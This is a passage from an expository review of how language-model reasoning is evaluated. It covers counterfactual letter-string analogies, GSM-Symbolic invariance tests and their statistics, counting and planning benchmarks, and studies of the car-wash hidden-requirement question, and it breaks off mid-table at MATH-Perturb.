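Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered Hodel and West, and an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, with an experiment in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that a reshuffled alphabet requires the solver to convert letters into positions by counting along a list, and that language models are known to count badly. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, as judging sentences on request was in Hu and Frank's experiment. GPT-4 might be able to reason by analogy and still fail because it miscounts.

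To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that can write and run code. In one puzzle, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code that looked up the letters' positions, which were 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14 and 17 for the second. It identified the change as an increase of two in the last position, applied it to k w b f and got k w b t, which is correct. The prompt had not mentioned code, positions or the size of the step.

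Ninety-nine people answered puzzles with steps of one, and 97 others answered puzzles with steps of two. Each person answered six puzzles. GPT-4 without code answered 300 puzzles of each type, but GPT-4 with code answered only 60 of each because the researchers had to mark its long answers by hand. The accuracy of GPT-4 with code did not differ detectably from people's, whereas GPT-4 without code did much worse. But with only 120 puzzles, a moderate difference could go undetected, so "roughly human level" describes the result better than "equal".

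This first comparison also varied how much GPT-4 could reason. Without code, it was told to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length before replying. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), the published version of the reply, controls for this difference. GPT-4 alone scored 21.7 per cent, and the code-running version scored 22.5 per cent when the prompt told it not to use code. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning without code helped somewhat, but left it well below both people and the version with code. The gain therefore came from running code.

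Hodel and West had put their puzzles online before the training cutoff of this version of GPT-4, so the model could have seen them. Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a new alphabet and got nearly identical scores, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the model's performance.

### Errors that followed another rule

The correct answer to a letter-string puzzle is the one most people prefer, but other answers can be defensible. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of a reshuffled alphabet. Sorting h r q a j the same way gives j r q a h. The example also fits a cruder rule, "swap the second and fourth letters", but the scoring counts its answer, h a q r j, as wrong.

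The 2024 version of the reply classified 23 of the 50 errors made by GPT-4 with code, or 46 per cent, as following a valid alternative rule of this kind. The published version gives 38 per cent. Both versions compare their figure with 39 per cent for people, based on 184 human errors that Lewis and Mitchell had classified. Lewis and Mitchell found 22 per cent for GPT-4 without code and about 6 per cent for GPT-3.

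Webb and colleagues suggest that the code made GPT-4's mistakes more human-like. The comparison is loose because the share of human-like errors depends on which puzzles produce them. Lewis and Mitchell sampled up to five wrong GPT answers from each combination of puzzle kind and alphabet, whereas Webb and colleagues counted all 50 errors, which were very unevenly spread. GPT-4 with code never gave the expected answer to the 20 puzzles that ask the solver to replace an out-of-place letter, although 16 of its answers fitted another rule. It also got 14 of the 20 sorting puzzles wrong, but only 16 of the 80 puzzles of the other four kinds. Webb and colleagues report that people's scores followed a broadly similar pattern across the kinds, though there were few puzzles of each. Lewis and Mitchell interpret the same pattern as a limit of the code, which helps when a puzzle converts neatly into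 a number sequence and much less otherwise.

### Removing a demand or supplying a procedure

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting, and add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed them to exclude arithmetic on letter positions. A person with the new alphabet on screen can find b and read the next letter, or the one after that for a step of two, without knowing that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4's near-perfect score on the comprehension check supports this view, because it shows that the model could find the next letter in a reshuffled alphabet when asked directly.

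But the check tested only the ability to go from a letter to its successor. To discover the rule in a puzzle, the solver must also look at two letters and say how they are related. Webb and colleagues found GPT-4 very poor at this. It correctly named the distance between two letters of the reshuffled alphabet in only 10.8 per cent of cases. The distances ranged from two places back to two places forward.

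Webb and colleagues attribute this figure to a weakness in counting. Relying on the ordinary alphabet could also explain it, since k and w are neighbours in the new order but twelve places apart in the usual one. Lewis and Mitchell did find errors in which the GPT models had used the normal alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. Asking for the same distances in the ordinary alphabet would help to separate the two explanations. If GPT-4 did well there, its problem would be with unfamiliar orders rather than counting.

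The code's contribution can also be described in two ways. It may have only given GPT-4 the positions and left the analogy to the model. The worked example fits this description, since GPT-4 itself identified the step from 15 to 17 and applied it to the new string. Or the code may have turned an unfamiliar order into the familiar order of the whole numbers, and so removed the one difficulty the variant was meant to test. Webb and colleagues accept that people do not solve these puzzles by running code, and that the code in effect re-expressed the altered puzzle in a familiar form. They reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them as known ones, and that GPT-4 did this without being told to. The same issue arises when a solver adds in base 9 by converting to base 10.

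One group of failures is evidence against the first description. On puzzles that required extending a sequence by a step of two, the code version got nine out of ten wrong. In those cases it had assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it. Webb and colleagues take this as more evidence of poor counting. But working out how the last letter relates to the one before it is a large part of solving the analogy, so a tool that supplies that relation does more than clerical work.

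Contrary to what Hodel and West's argument suggests, GPT-4's failures without code do not show that it had merely recalled answers to ordinary puzzles. A general procedure with the usual alphabet built in would fail in the same way, just as the base-ten column adder fails in base 9. The failures support Lewis and Mitchell's narrower claim that the model's ability did not, on its own, carry over to a new letter order. The success with code shows what the model and the code can do together.

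### Comparing people and models fairly

The two sides used human scores for different purposes. The 2022 study treated GPT-3's advantage over students as evidence of a general ability. Hodel and West reject that use, pointing out that adults would probably beat children on these puzzles, yet nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy. They use human scores only to check that the altered puzzles are still reasonable. Even for that purpose, the choice of participants matters. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the original students on the simplest ordinary puzzles, possibly because of differences in recruitment or procedure, so part of GPT-3's early lead depended on which people it was compared with.

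How scores change from one alphabet to another is more informative than their level. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave very simple letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four language models. Each puzzle appeared in the Latin alphabet, in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols. These are the mean percentages correct:

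| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children on Latin letters and 19 points lower on symbols. The model would have seemed better at analogies than the children if they had been compared only on the familiar alphabet. The children's scores stayed steady, so the symbol puzzles were no harder for people who could see the list.

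Alphabets that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model, which receives the list as tokens and cannot trace it with a finger. Stevenson and colleagues therefore tested the component skills separately, giving each model an ordered list and asking which item came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well on this in all three alphabets, but its analogies got worse from Latin to Greek to symbols, so a lack of these skills does not explain its decline. Llama, by contrast, did poorly at both finding neighbours in the symbol list and solving the symbol analogies.

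They also tested each transformation rule alone. The models had no trouble repeating a letter, which requires no knowledge of the order, in any alphabet, but with symbols all of them struggled to find the previous item or the item two places ahead. Each rule had only five test questions per alphabet. A model that gets a step right nine times in ten will fail more often on a puzzle that needs that step several times.

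The models' symbol scores may be too low. The list printed in the paper has a question mark between the opening brace and the equals sign, but the answer key treats the equals sign as the symbol after the brace. The adults scored 89 per cent, which suggests that they saw a list that matched the key. If the models' prompts contained the printed list, the scoring marked some right answers wrong. This would not affect the fall from Latin to Greek.

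People and models differed most in how much time they had to work. Lewis and Mitchell allowed people 20 to 30 minutes for 14 puzzles, but cut off each model's answer to a letter puzzle at its closing bracket. Stevenson and colleagues limited the models to ten tokens. Lewis and Mitchell defend short answers by arguing that the original claim was about solving new puzzles from a simple prompt. Their test is fair for that claim, but not for a claim about what a model is able to do. GPT-4 did better when it wrote out its reasoning, so part of the failure came from answering at once, but extra working was not enough for this model to match people.

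### Newer models

Stevenson and colleagues published their study in a journal in April 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) gave Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles to Llama-3.1 70B with one worked example in each prompt. Even with this example, the model's accuracy fell as the alphabet departed further from the usual one.

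*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and a Gemma model on 500 puzzles for each rule, all in the ordinary alphabet. With two examples in the prompt, both models largely solved the successor puzzles, but predecessor puzzles remained harder. On these, Gemma always got the unchanged last letter right, but it got the first letter, which had to move back one place, right in only 23.6 per cent of cases. Difficulty therefore varies between rules even within the ordinary alphabet, so experiments that compare alphabets need the same mix of rules in each.

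None of these teams gave the reshuffled puzzles to a reasoning model that could write out long reasoning. Such a model could number the letters in its own text, as GPT-4 did with code. If that closed the gap, the objection that code had supplied an outside procedure would be much weaker, because the model would have carried out every step itself.

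## Changing details that should not matter

An invariance test changes surface details, such as the names, numbers or wording in a story problem, or the kind of object to be counted. This differs from reshuffling the alphabet in a letter puzzle, which changes the right answer. A solver that carries out a general procedure without error should score the same on every version, so a lower score on the new ones is some evidence of narrower rules or stored answers. Passing is weaker evidence of a general procedure, because a solver that ignores details will also pass, and will then go wrong where a detail matters, as when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

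Suppose a model answers 100 problems and then 50 new versions of the set. The mean drop is its accuracy on the originals minus its average accuracy on the new versions. The spread is how much its accuracy varies across the 50 versions, usually expressed as a standard deviation. Per-item consistency is how often the model's result on a problem, right or wrong, stays the same when the details change. A model that always gets 80 problems right, but a different 80 each time, has no mean drop and no spread but poor consistency.

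### School problems with new names and numbers

The best-known invariance test uses GSM8K, a popular public collection of school word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates. Names, foods, currencies and numbers became variables, with permitted values and conditions that keep each problem sensible, such as requiring a division to come out whole. They filled in each template 50 times, read ten samples of each by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. They tested 25 models, which saw eight worked examples before each question and wrote out their steps.

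In a further version, which they called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing in the solution. These are the percentages correct for five of the models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
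| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored higher on the original questions than they did, on average, on the new versions. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of new questions were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test questions were in the training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that the models reproduce reasoning steps seen in training and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

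### How much scores vary by chance

A model that gets each question right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, will average 90 on a test of 100 questions. The standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is 3 points. It will score below 84 or above 96 on roughly one test in twenty. The best and worst of fifty such tests will typically lie about 13 points apart, although the model has not changed.

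*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) uses this reasoning to argue that the variation in GSM-Symbolic is unsurprising. The reported spreads are smaller than the calculation predicts. At Gemma2-9B's average of 79.1 per cent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 4.1 points, but the reported figure is 3.0. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that a model tends to get questions made from the same template right or wrong together.

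Mirzadeh and colleagues replied, in a later version of their paper, that a coin-tossing model is the wrong standard for a reasoner. They imagine a pupil who takes a test of ten easy questions and ten that are beyond him. He scores ten every time, whereas the number of heads in twenty coin tosses has a standard deviation of 2.2. They argue that whether someone solves a problem should depend on whether they understand it, not on the names in it. When the names were changed, Gemma2-9B often failed problems that it had solved in their original form.

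Per-item consistency can give the two positions common ground. If the questions within a set vary independently, a spread of 3.0 points implies that Gemma2-9B gets the same result on two versions of the same question about 82 per cent of the time. That is well above the 67 per cent expected from pure chance at its level of accuracy, and well below the 100 per cent expected of an ideal pupil. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people also make mistakes but think they do so very rarely on sums this simple, though the study did not test any people.

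The mean drop has a different statistical problem. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so it is uncertain by several points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as exact. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, they found no statistically significant change at the usual 5% level for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that their results are not significant under these assumptions.

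Two of those four significant results also look doubtful. The published table gives the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-7B the same average and spread on the new questions, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. It does the same for the two versions of Llama3-8B, whose original scores differ by 13 points. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

A non-significant change does not show that the models are invariant, because a test with 100 original questions would usually miss a true fall of five points. The general downward trend is also hard to dismiss. When Ivanova and colleagues compared seven of the larger models as a group, the drop was just significant, and for seven smaller ones it was just short of significance in a two-sided test.

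### Larger numbers and different wording

Some of the drop may come from harder arithmetic. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as their example, the original problem involves 62 toys, but the new versions allow 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models add numbers of various lengths correctly, then estimated each model's chance of getting all three of the template's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was 82.1 per cent with the published ranges and 86.6 per cent with ranges close to the original numbers. This difference of 4.5 points is not far from the model's whole drop of 5.9. For Llama3-8B-instruct, whose accuracy had not dropped at all, the ranges made a difference of less than one point. The estimates fit both models' results well, but they come from one template out of 100.

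Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked all the templates and found that the new questions do contain larger numbers overall. They also reran 20 of the open models, which gave them results for every question and let them compare each one with its own variants, as the earlier critics could not. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, but for four of those the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers.

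Długosz and colleagues then varied the style of the worked examples in the prompt. The drop in phi-2, a small model, persisted when the examples used ordinary prose but disappeared when they showed short computer programs, which let software do the arithmetic. The model's difficulty was probably with calculation. The drop in gemma-2b, another small model, disappeared when the examples first listed the given quantities and stated what to find, which suggests that it had trouble tracking what each number referred to. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they could find no explanation except patterns learned from training data. They studied only models with under 30 billion parameters, all from the original study, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

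When only the wording of a problem changes, larger numbers cannot explain a drop in performance. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), a study of reworded GSM8K problems, 11 of 14 models did significantly worse on the unfiltered paraphrases. GPT-4.1's performance fell by 2.8 per cent and Llama-3.1 405B's by 4.8 per cent. Under the strictest filter, these drops grew to 12 and 13 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which paraphrases the experimenter includes.

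In a part of their study that used analogies between short stories, Lewis and Mitchell changed the order of the possible answers. This strongly affected the GPT models' choices but not people's. The models also seemed more sensitive than people to paraphrases of the stories.

### Kiwis that were a bit small

Adding an irrelevant clause had by far the largest effect. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model in the original study did significantly worse on such questions, and falls of 20 to 60 points are too large for a more careful statistical analysis to remove. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause generally did not help,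 although a few of the weaker models improved a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues take the subtraction as a sign that models turn phrases into operations without understanding them. But school problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so a reader could sensibly guess that the writer meant the five small kiwis to matter. The original study had no human control group to show how often people make the same guess.

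*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to separate the two explanations. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant. On the full set, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by amounts like those seen in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed the check, they lost between zero and two points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from chance. One clause that passed offered a discount for buying more anchors than the customer in the problem wanted. One that failed gave last month's price for the same goods.

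Ambiguity clearly accounts for much of the effect in the new set, but it is less clear how much it accounts for in the old one. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked the clauses instead of GPT-5.5, it kept 36 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent. The two models agreed only weakly, although the falls in accuracy disappeared with either one as judge. The method is also partly circular, because a language model chose the clauses that language models would recognise as irrelevant. If models tend to mistake details such as the small kiwis for relevant ones, a model acting as judge would label those questions ambiguous and remove them. A panel of people solving the same questions would settle the matter better.

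### Counting cities and chemicals

A word problem requires reading, planning and arithmetic, and a drop in accuracy can come from any of these. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) therefore uses a much simpler task. In its benchmark, WhatCounts, a model sees a list of items separated by vertical bars and has to count them. The list has no duplicates or items to exclude. The items are addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols, and the lists run from fewer than 20 items to more than 550.

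The semantic gap is a model's accuracy on its best kind of item minus its accuracy on its worst. It was 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2, so the claim that frontier models vary by over 40 points rests on o3 alone. The smaller gaps may be mostly noise, because the difference between a best and a worst score can never be negative and chance pushes it up. The published gaps are consistent with a design that used 80 lists for each kind of item. With that many lists, a model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent on all six kinds could show a gap of about 14 points by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain Claude's gap and does not explain o3's.

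Most of the experiment consists of controls. Naming the separator in the prompt hardly changed the gap for o3 or Claude. Putting tags around every item also made little difference for those two, but it cut DeepSeek's gap from 14 points to 2.5. All the models except o3 were better at copying out the list and adding the tags than at counting, so they could mostly tell where one item ended and the next began.

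Length is harder to control. A chemical name takes about 41 tokens on average and a city about 3, so a list of 600 chemicals has far more tokens than a list of 600 cities. Ríos-García and colleagues also ran a version in which all lists had about the same number of tokens, and every model's gap was then above 25 points. But a list of 10,000 tokens holds roughly 240 chemicals or 3,000 cities, and counting to 3,000 is harder than counting to 240. They point out that length cannot fully explain the gaps, since models did surprisingly badly on short symbols and well on the longer phone numbers.

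It is also doubtful whether the meaning of the items matters. Shuffling the tokens inside each item, which destroys most of its meaning, changed the scores, especially o3's. But when the prompt also named the separator, the results were close to those for unshuffled lists. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude in an appendix that models may respond to the distribution of tokens rather than their meaning. This is still a failure of invariance, because a counting procedure should work for any tokens, but "semantic" may be the wrong word for it.

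The wrong answers are more revealing than the gap. For every model, more than half of them were multiples of ten, compared with the tenth expected if errors were random. Someone who loses their place while counting 600 items might end up at 597 or 604, whereas a wrong answer that is a round number looks like an estimate. Asking o3 for more reasoning effort left its accuracy about the same and tended to widen the gap. Giving the models a Python tool raised accuracy but also widened the gap. A list's contents do not affect a program that counts its items, so the remaining errors must come from other steps, such as copying the list into the program or deciding not to use one.

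### Renamed actions and improbable answers

Planning problems make it easier to change only the subject matter. In Blocksworld, the solver must turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues kept the rules the same but gave the actions unrelated names, so "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". Swapping the words turns any correct plan for one version into a correct plan for the other, and a conventional planning program solves both equally well.

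In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that the best ordinary language model solved about 63 per cent of the standard problems, and that none reached 5 per cent on the renamed ones. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the standard problems and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones. It solved only 37.3 per cent when random strings of characters replaced the misleading words, so misleading associations with "attack" and "feast" can't be the main obstacle. Familiar words of any sort may be easier to keep apart over a long working than strings of nonsense. The reasoning model's drop of 45 points was not much smaller than the ordinary models', but it still solved about half the renamed problems, so it must have a good part of a procedure that does not depend on the names.

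The probability of the answer can also affect accuracy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the models' original training, which rewards predicting probable text. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better on probable examples and used fewer reasoning tokens on them.

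A model can show such a bias even if it has a decoding procedure. Suppose it decodes letter by letter, with some errors, and its decoding favours the correct word over a similar one by 20 to 1. If the similar word is 100 times as common in that position, it wins by 5 to 1 when the model combines the decoding with word frequency. Proofreaders miss misprints in much the same way. If the decoding were perfect, the evidence from the letters would outweigh any expectation and the bias would disappear. On this account, a reasoning model, which decodes more carefully, should show a smaller bias but not necessarily none. McCoy and colleagues found roughly this for o1.

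### People and believable content

People fail invariance tests too. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Most people choose the wrong cards. But most choose the right ones when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over a certain age, even though the logic is the same. People also accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion.

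*Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) compared people and language models on the Wason selection task, on syllogisms, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both tended to do better when the content supported the correct inference, as did Wu and colleagues' models when the premises agreed with common knowledge. If a content effect proved that a solver has no general capacity for logic, most people would lack one, a conclusion few psychologists would accept.

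But the comparison with people does not excuse every failure by a model. A similar bias in people and models could have different causes, and the human results have led some psychologists to conclude that people often do not use formal logic on these tasks. Effects also differ in size and kind. An adult who can count does not lose the ability when the list changes from cities to street addresses, though he may well lose his place more often in a long list of chemical names.

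### Missing procedure or noisy execution

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that an algorithm's behaviour cannot depend on the meaning of its inputs, and that language models therefore only approximate algorithms. The first claim is true of an algorithm as a sequence of steps, but a system that runs one has to read the input, choose the procedure, carry out the steps and report the result, and content can interfere at each point. As with the column adders, a system can use a general method and still give wrong answers because it misreads the input.

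The two explanations make different predictions. If the solver follows a general procedure but occasionally slips, errors should become more common as steps are added, wrong answers should mostly lie near the right one, and help with the error-prone step, such as arithmetic, should remove the difference between versions. If the solver lacks the procedure and uses a narrower rule, it should make the same characteristic mistake on many problems of the same type, and help with the arithmetic should make little difference. Repeating a question is a weak test, because a model set to always choose the most probable next token will usually repeat its slip. The experimenter also has to vary the wording or the names.

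By these standards the evidence is mixed. The effect of larger numbers on phi-2 disappeared when software did the calculating, which is consistent with slips in execution. Subtracting the kiwis was not a slip, because two quite different models made the same mistake, but it could reflect either a crude rule or a reasonable reading of a badly posed question. The round numbers in WhatCounts are the best evidence here that a model is using something other than the task's general procedure, but they show only what the model does when it fails. It may count short lists and estimate long ones, as most people would if asked for a quick answer.

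Two studies of the computation inside models suggest that a model can use a shared mechanism across tasks and still give unreliable results. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) identifies one group of components in Llama-3.1-70B that compares the current position with a target length. The model uses it for tasks as different as writing a sentence of exactly twelve words and ending a DNA sequence at the right place. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examines counts of a repeated symbol and traces the models' errors to a failure to route information to the output. A test that checks only answers would score such a model as unable to count.

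## Small edits that change the correct answer

An answer-changing edit, the opposite of an invariance test, alters one detail of a familiar question so that the usual answer or method is wrong. For example, a solver can say how many legs a chicken in a picture has from memory or by counting them. Both methods work for a normal chicken, but only counting gives the right answer if the picture shows three legs. In an altered-rule variant, such as base-9 addition, the prompt states the change, whereas here the solver has to notice it.

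When a small edit changes the correct answer, a specific wrong answer is more informative than a drop in accuracy, because the experimenter can predict which error a solver relying on memory would make. If the predicted error is "two" and the solver answers "two" rather than "four" or "five", slips are a poor explanation. This works only if there are several possible wrong answers. If a question has only two possible answers, every error matches the prediction, and the experimenter needs other evidence, such as a score well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

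In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested whether systems that judge if one sentence follows from another say yes whenever the second reuses the words of the first. Their test set, HANS, includes pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, such as "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The systems had done well on ordinary pairs, but they mostly said yes to pairs like this one and did far worse than guessing.

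Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed a broader method, the contrast set. People familiar with a test set edit some of its questions by hand, usually so that the correct answer changes. For example, they might alter a few words to make a favourable film review unfavourable. Building a contrast set doesn't require a theory about which heuristic a system uses, so it can reveal faults nobody suspected, but errors on it are harder to interpret than errors on HANS.

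### The car wash

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that the stated distance outweighs the unstated need for the car. One chatbot in its examples said the question was trickier than it sounds, but still recommended walking unless the user had trouble getting about. On *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of such brainteasers, models averaged 40 per cent on questions with hidden physical requirements. The paper argues that models have the relevant knowledge but do not use it.

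In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how the answer depends on distance. They compared the probabilities that seven models with public parameters gave to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer, with no written working. Six models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six phrasings of the question, while the reverse was always true for GPT-OSS-120B.

The experimenters then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A solver that took account of the car would choose to drive to the car wash at any distance. Instead, every model's preference for walking faded along the same S-shaped (sigmoid) curve for both errands. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in every model. The car wash lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount, so the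 models switched to driving sooner. The table gives the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive:

| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

Li and colleagues conclude that the need for the car influences the decision but does not determine it. GPT-OSS-120B shows why a correct answer can be misleading. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it gave "walk" only about two and a half times the probability of "drive", so a modest shift was enough to make it favour driving. Its curve for the car wash still sloped like those of the models that failed.

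A model can have a sloping curve and still answer correctly. In a similar experiment with a cheaper shop that could not do the job, the models' preferences also varied with the price, but five of six models chose correctly at every price. Those five would go wrong only if the cheaper shop's price advantage were larger than any tested. The probabilities also reflect only a model's immediate answers, which might change if it wrote out its reasoning first.

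Li and colleagues also replaced either the distance or the goal in the question with other words. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. In the six failing models, the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the goal when the new words contradicted the old ones, and 1.2 to 19 times as much when the replacements were vaguer. The contradictory version made the extreme change from 100 metres to 100 kilometres, so the larger ratios are due in good part to the choice of words. Li and colleagues treat the ratios as only a rough ranking.

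### When the hidden requirement is removed

Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions with tempting cues, such as a short distance or a low price, and tested 14 models on them to see how common the failure is. On questions with a hidden requirement, the models averaged 84.2 per cent accuracy. The average was 61.5 per cent when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, and between 82 and 93 per cent for the other kinds of requirement, such as needing a shop that offers the right service.

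They then rewrote the questions to remove the requirement. The user now wants to buy a gift card at the car wash counter, so walking is the better choice. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these questions, and the average fell to 73.9 per cent. A model that answers "drive" to the original question may therefore do so because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend the more cautious option. Either kind of model gets full marks on the original question, much as the base-ten adder got full marks on 23 + 45 in base 9.

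This control has weaknesses. The rewritten questions differed from the originals by about ten words in length, and the language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders less often on the rewritten questions. The score of one of the 11 models fell by only a tenth of a point. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, of 100 scenarios in two nearly identical versions. In one scenario, changing the object from a couch to a lamp removes the difficulty of carrying it. Five people judged each version, and a scenario stayed in the test only if at least four of them agreed on the better option for each version.

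The models answered by choosing A or B. Selectivity is the share of answers choosing the restrictive option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, minus the share choosing it when the requirement does not. A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of zero. These are the results for four of the ten models, in per cent, and for the human raters:

| | Restrictive option, requirement present | Restrictive option, requirement absent | Selectivity (points) |
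|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

All ten models chose the restrictive option unnecessarily more often than they missed a requirement that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, which put it first on the usual score, but it ranked fourth on selectivity. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the raters' agreement also determined which scenarios were kept.

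Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to a car wash to get the car washed defeats the purpose of the trip. An adviser unsure which case applied might therefore reasonably lean towards driving. Low selectivity shows that a model's answers do not follow the requirement closely, but some of the excess caution may be sensible.

Questions with a requirement like the car wash's remained the hardest. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47 per cent of its answers and Llama 4 Scout in 28 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these questions right, so Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem is too sweeping, though it is true of GPT-5.4. Claude and Gemini did less well on car-wash questions in the earlier set of 500, which asked for free-form answers, so part of their success here may come from having only two options.

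Li and colleagues also added a clause that stated the requirement but not the answer, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Compared with an irrelevant clause of similar length, it raised the accuracy of two weaker models, Llama 4 Scout by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 12. With the clause, Llama chose correctly 97 per cent of the time, which suggests that its errors came mostly from missing the requirement rather than failing to act on it.

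Questions with the requirement removed also help test proposed remedies. Asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score on the 500 questions from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent, counting a question as correct only if all ten attempts were. But on the questions with a hidden requirement, its score fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent. The whole gain came from questions without the requirement, so an experimenter who looked only at the total would have missed that the prompt made the original problem worse.

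### Mathematics problems that need a new method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, applied small edits to harder problems. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, a public collection based on American school competitions, and wrote two new versions of each. One changed details but kept the method of solution. The other looked just as similar to the original but needed a different method. The correct answer changed in both. These are the percentages correct for five of the 18 models:

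| Model | Original | Same method | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|
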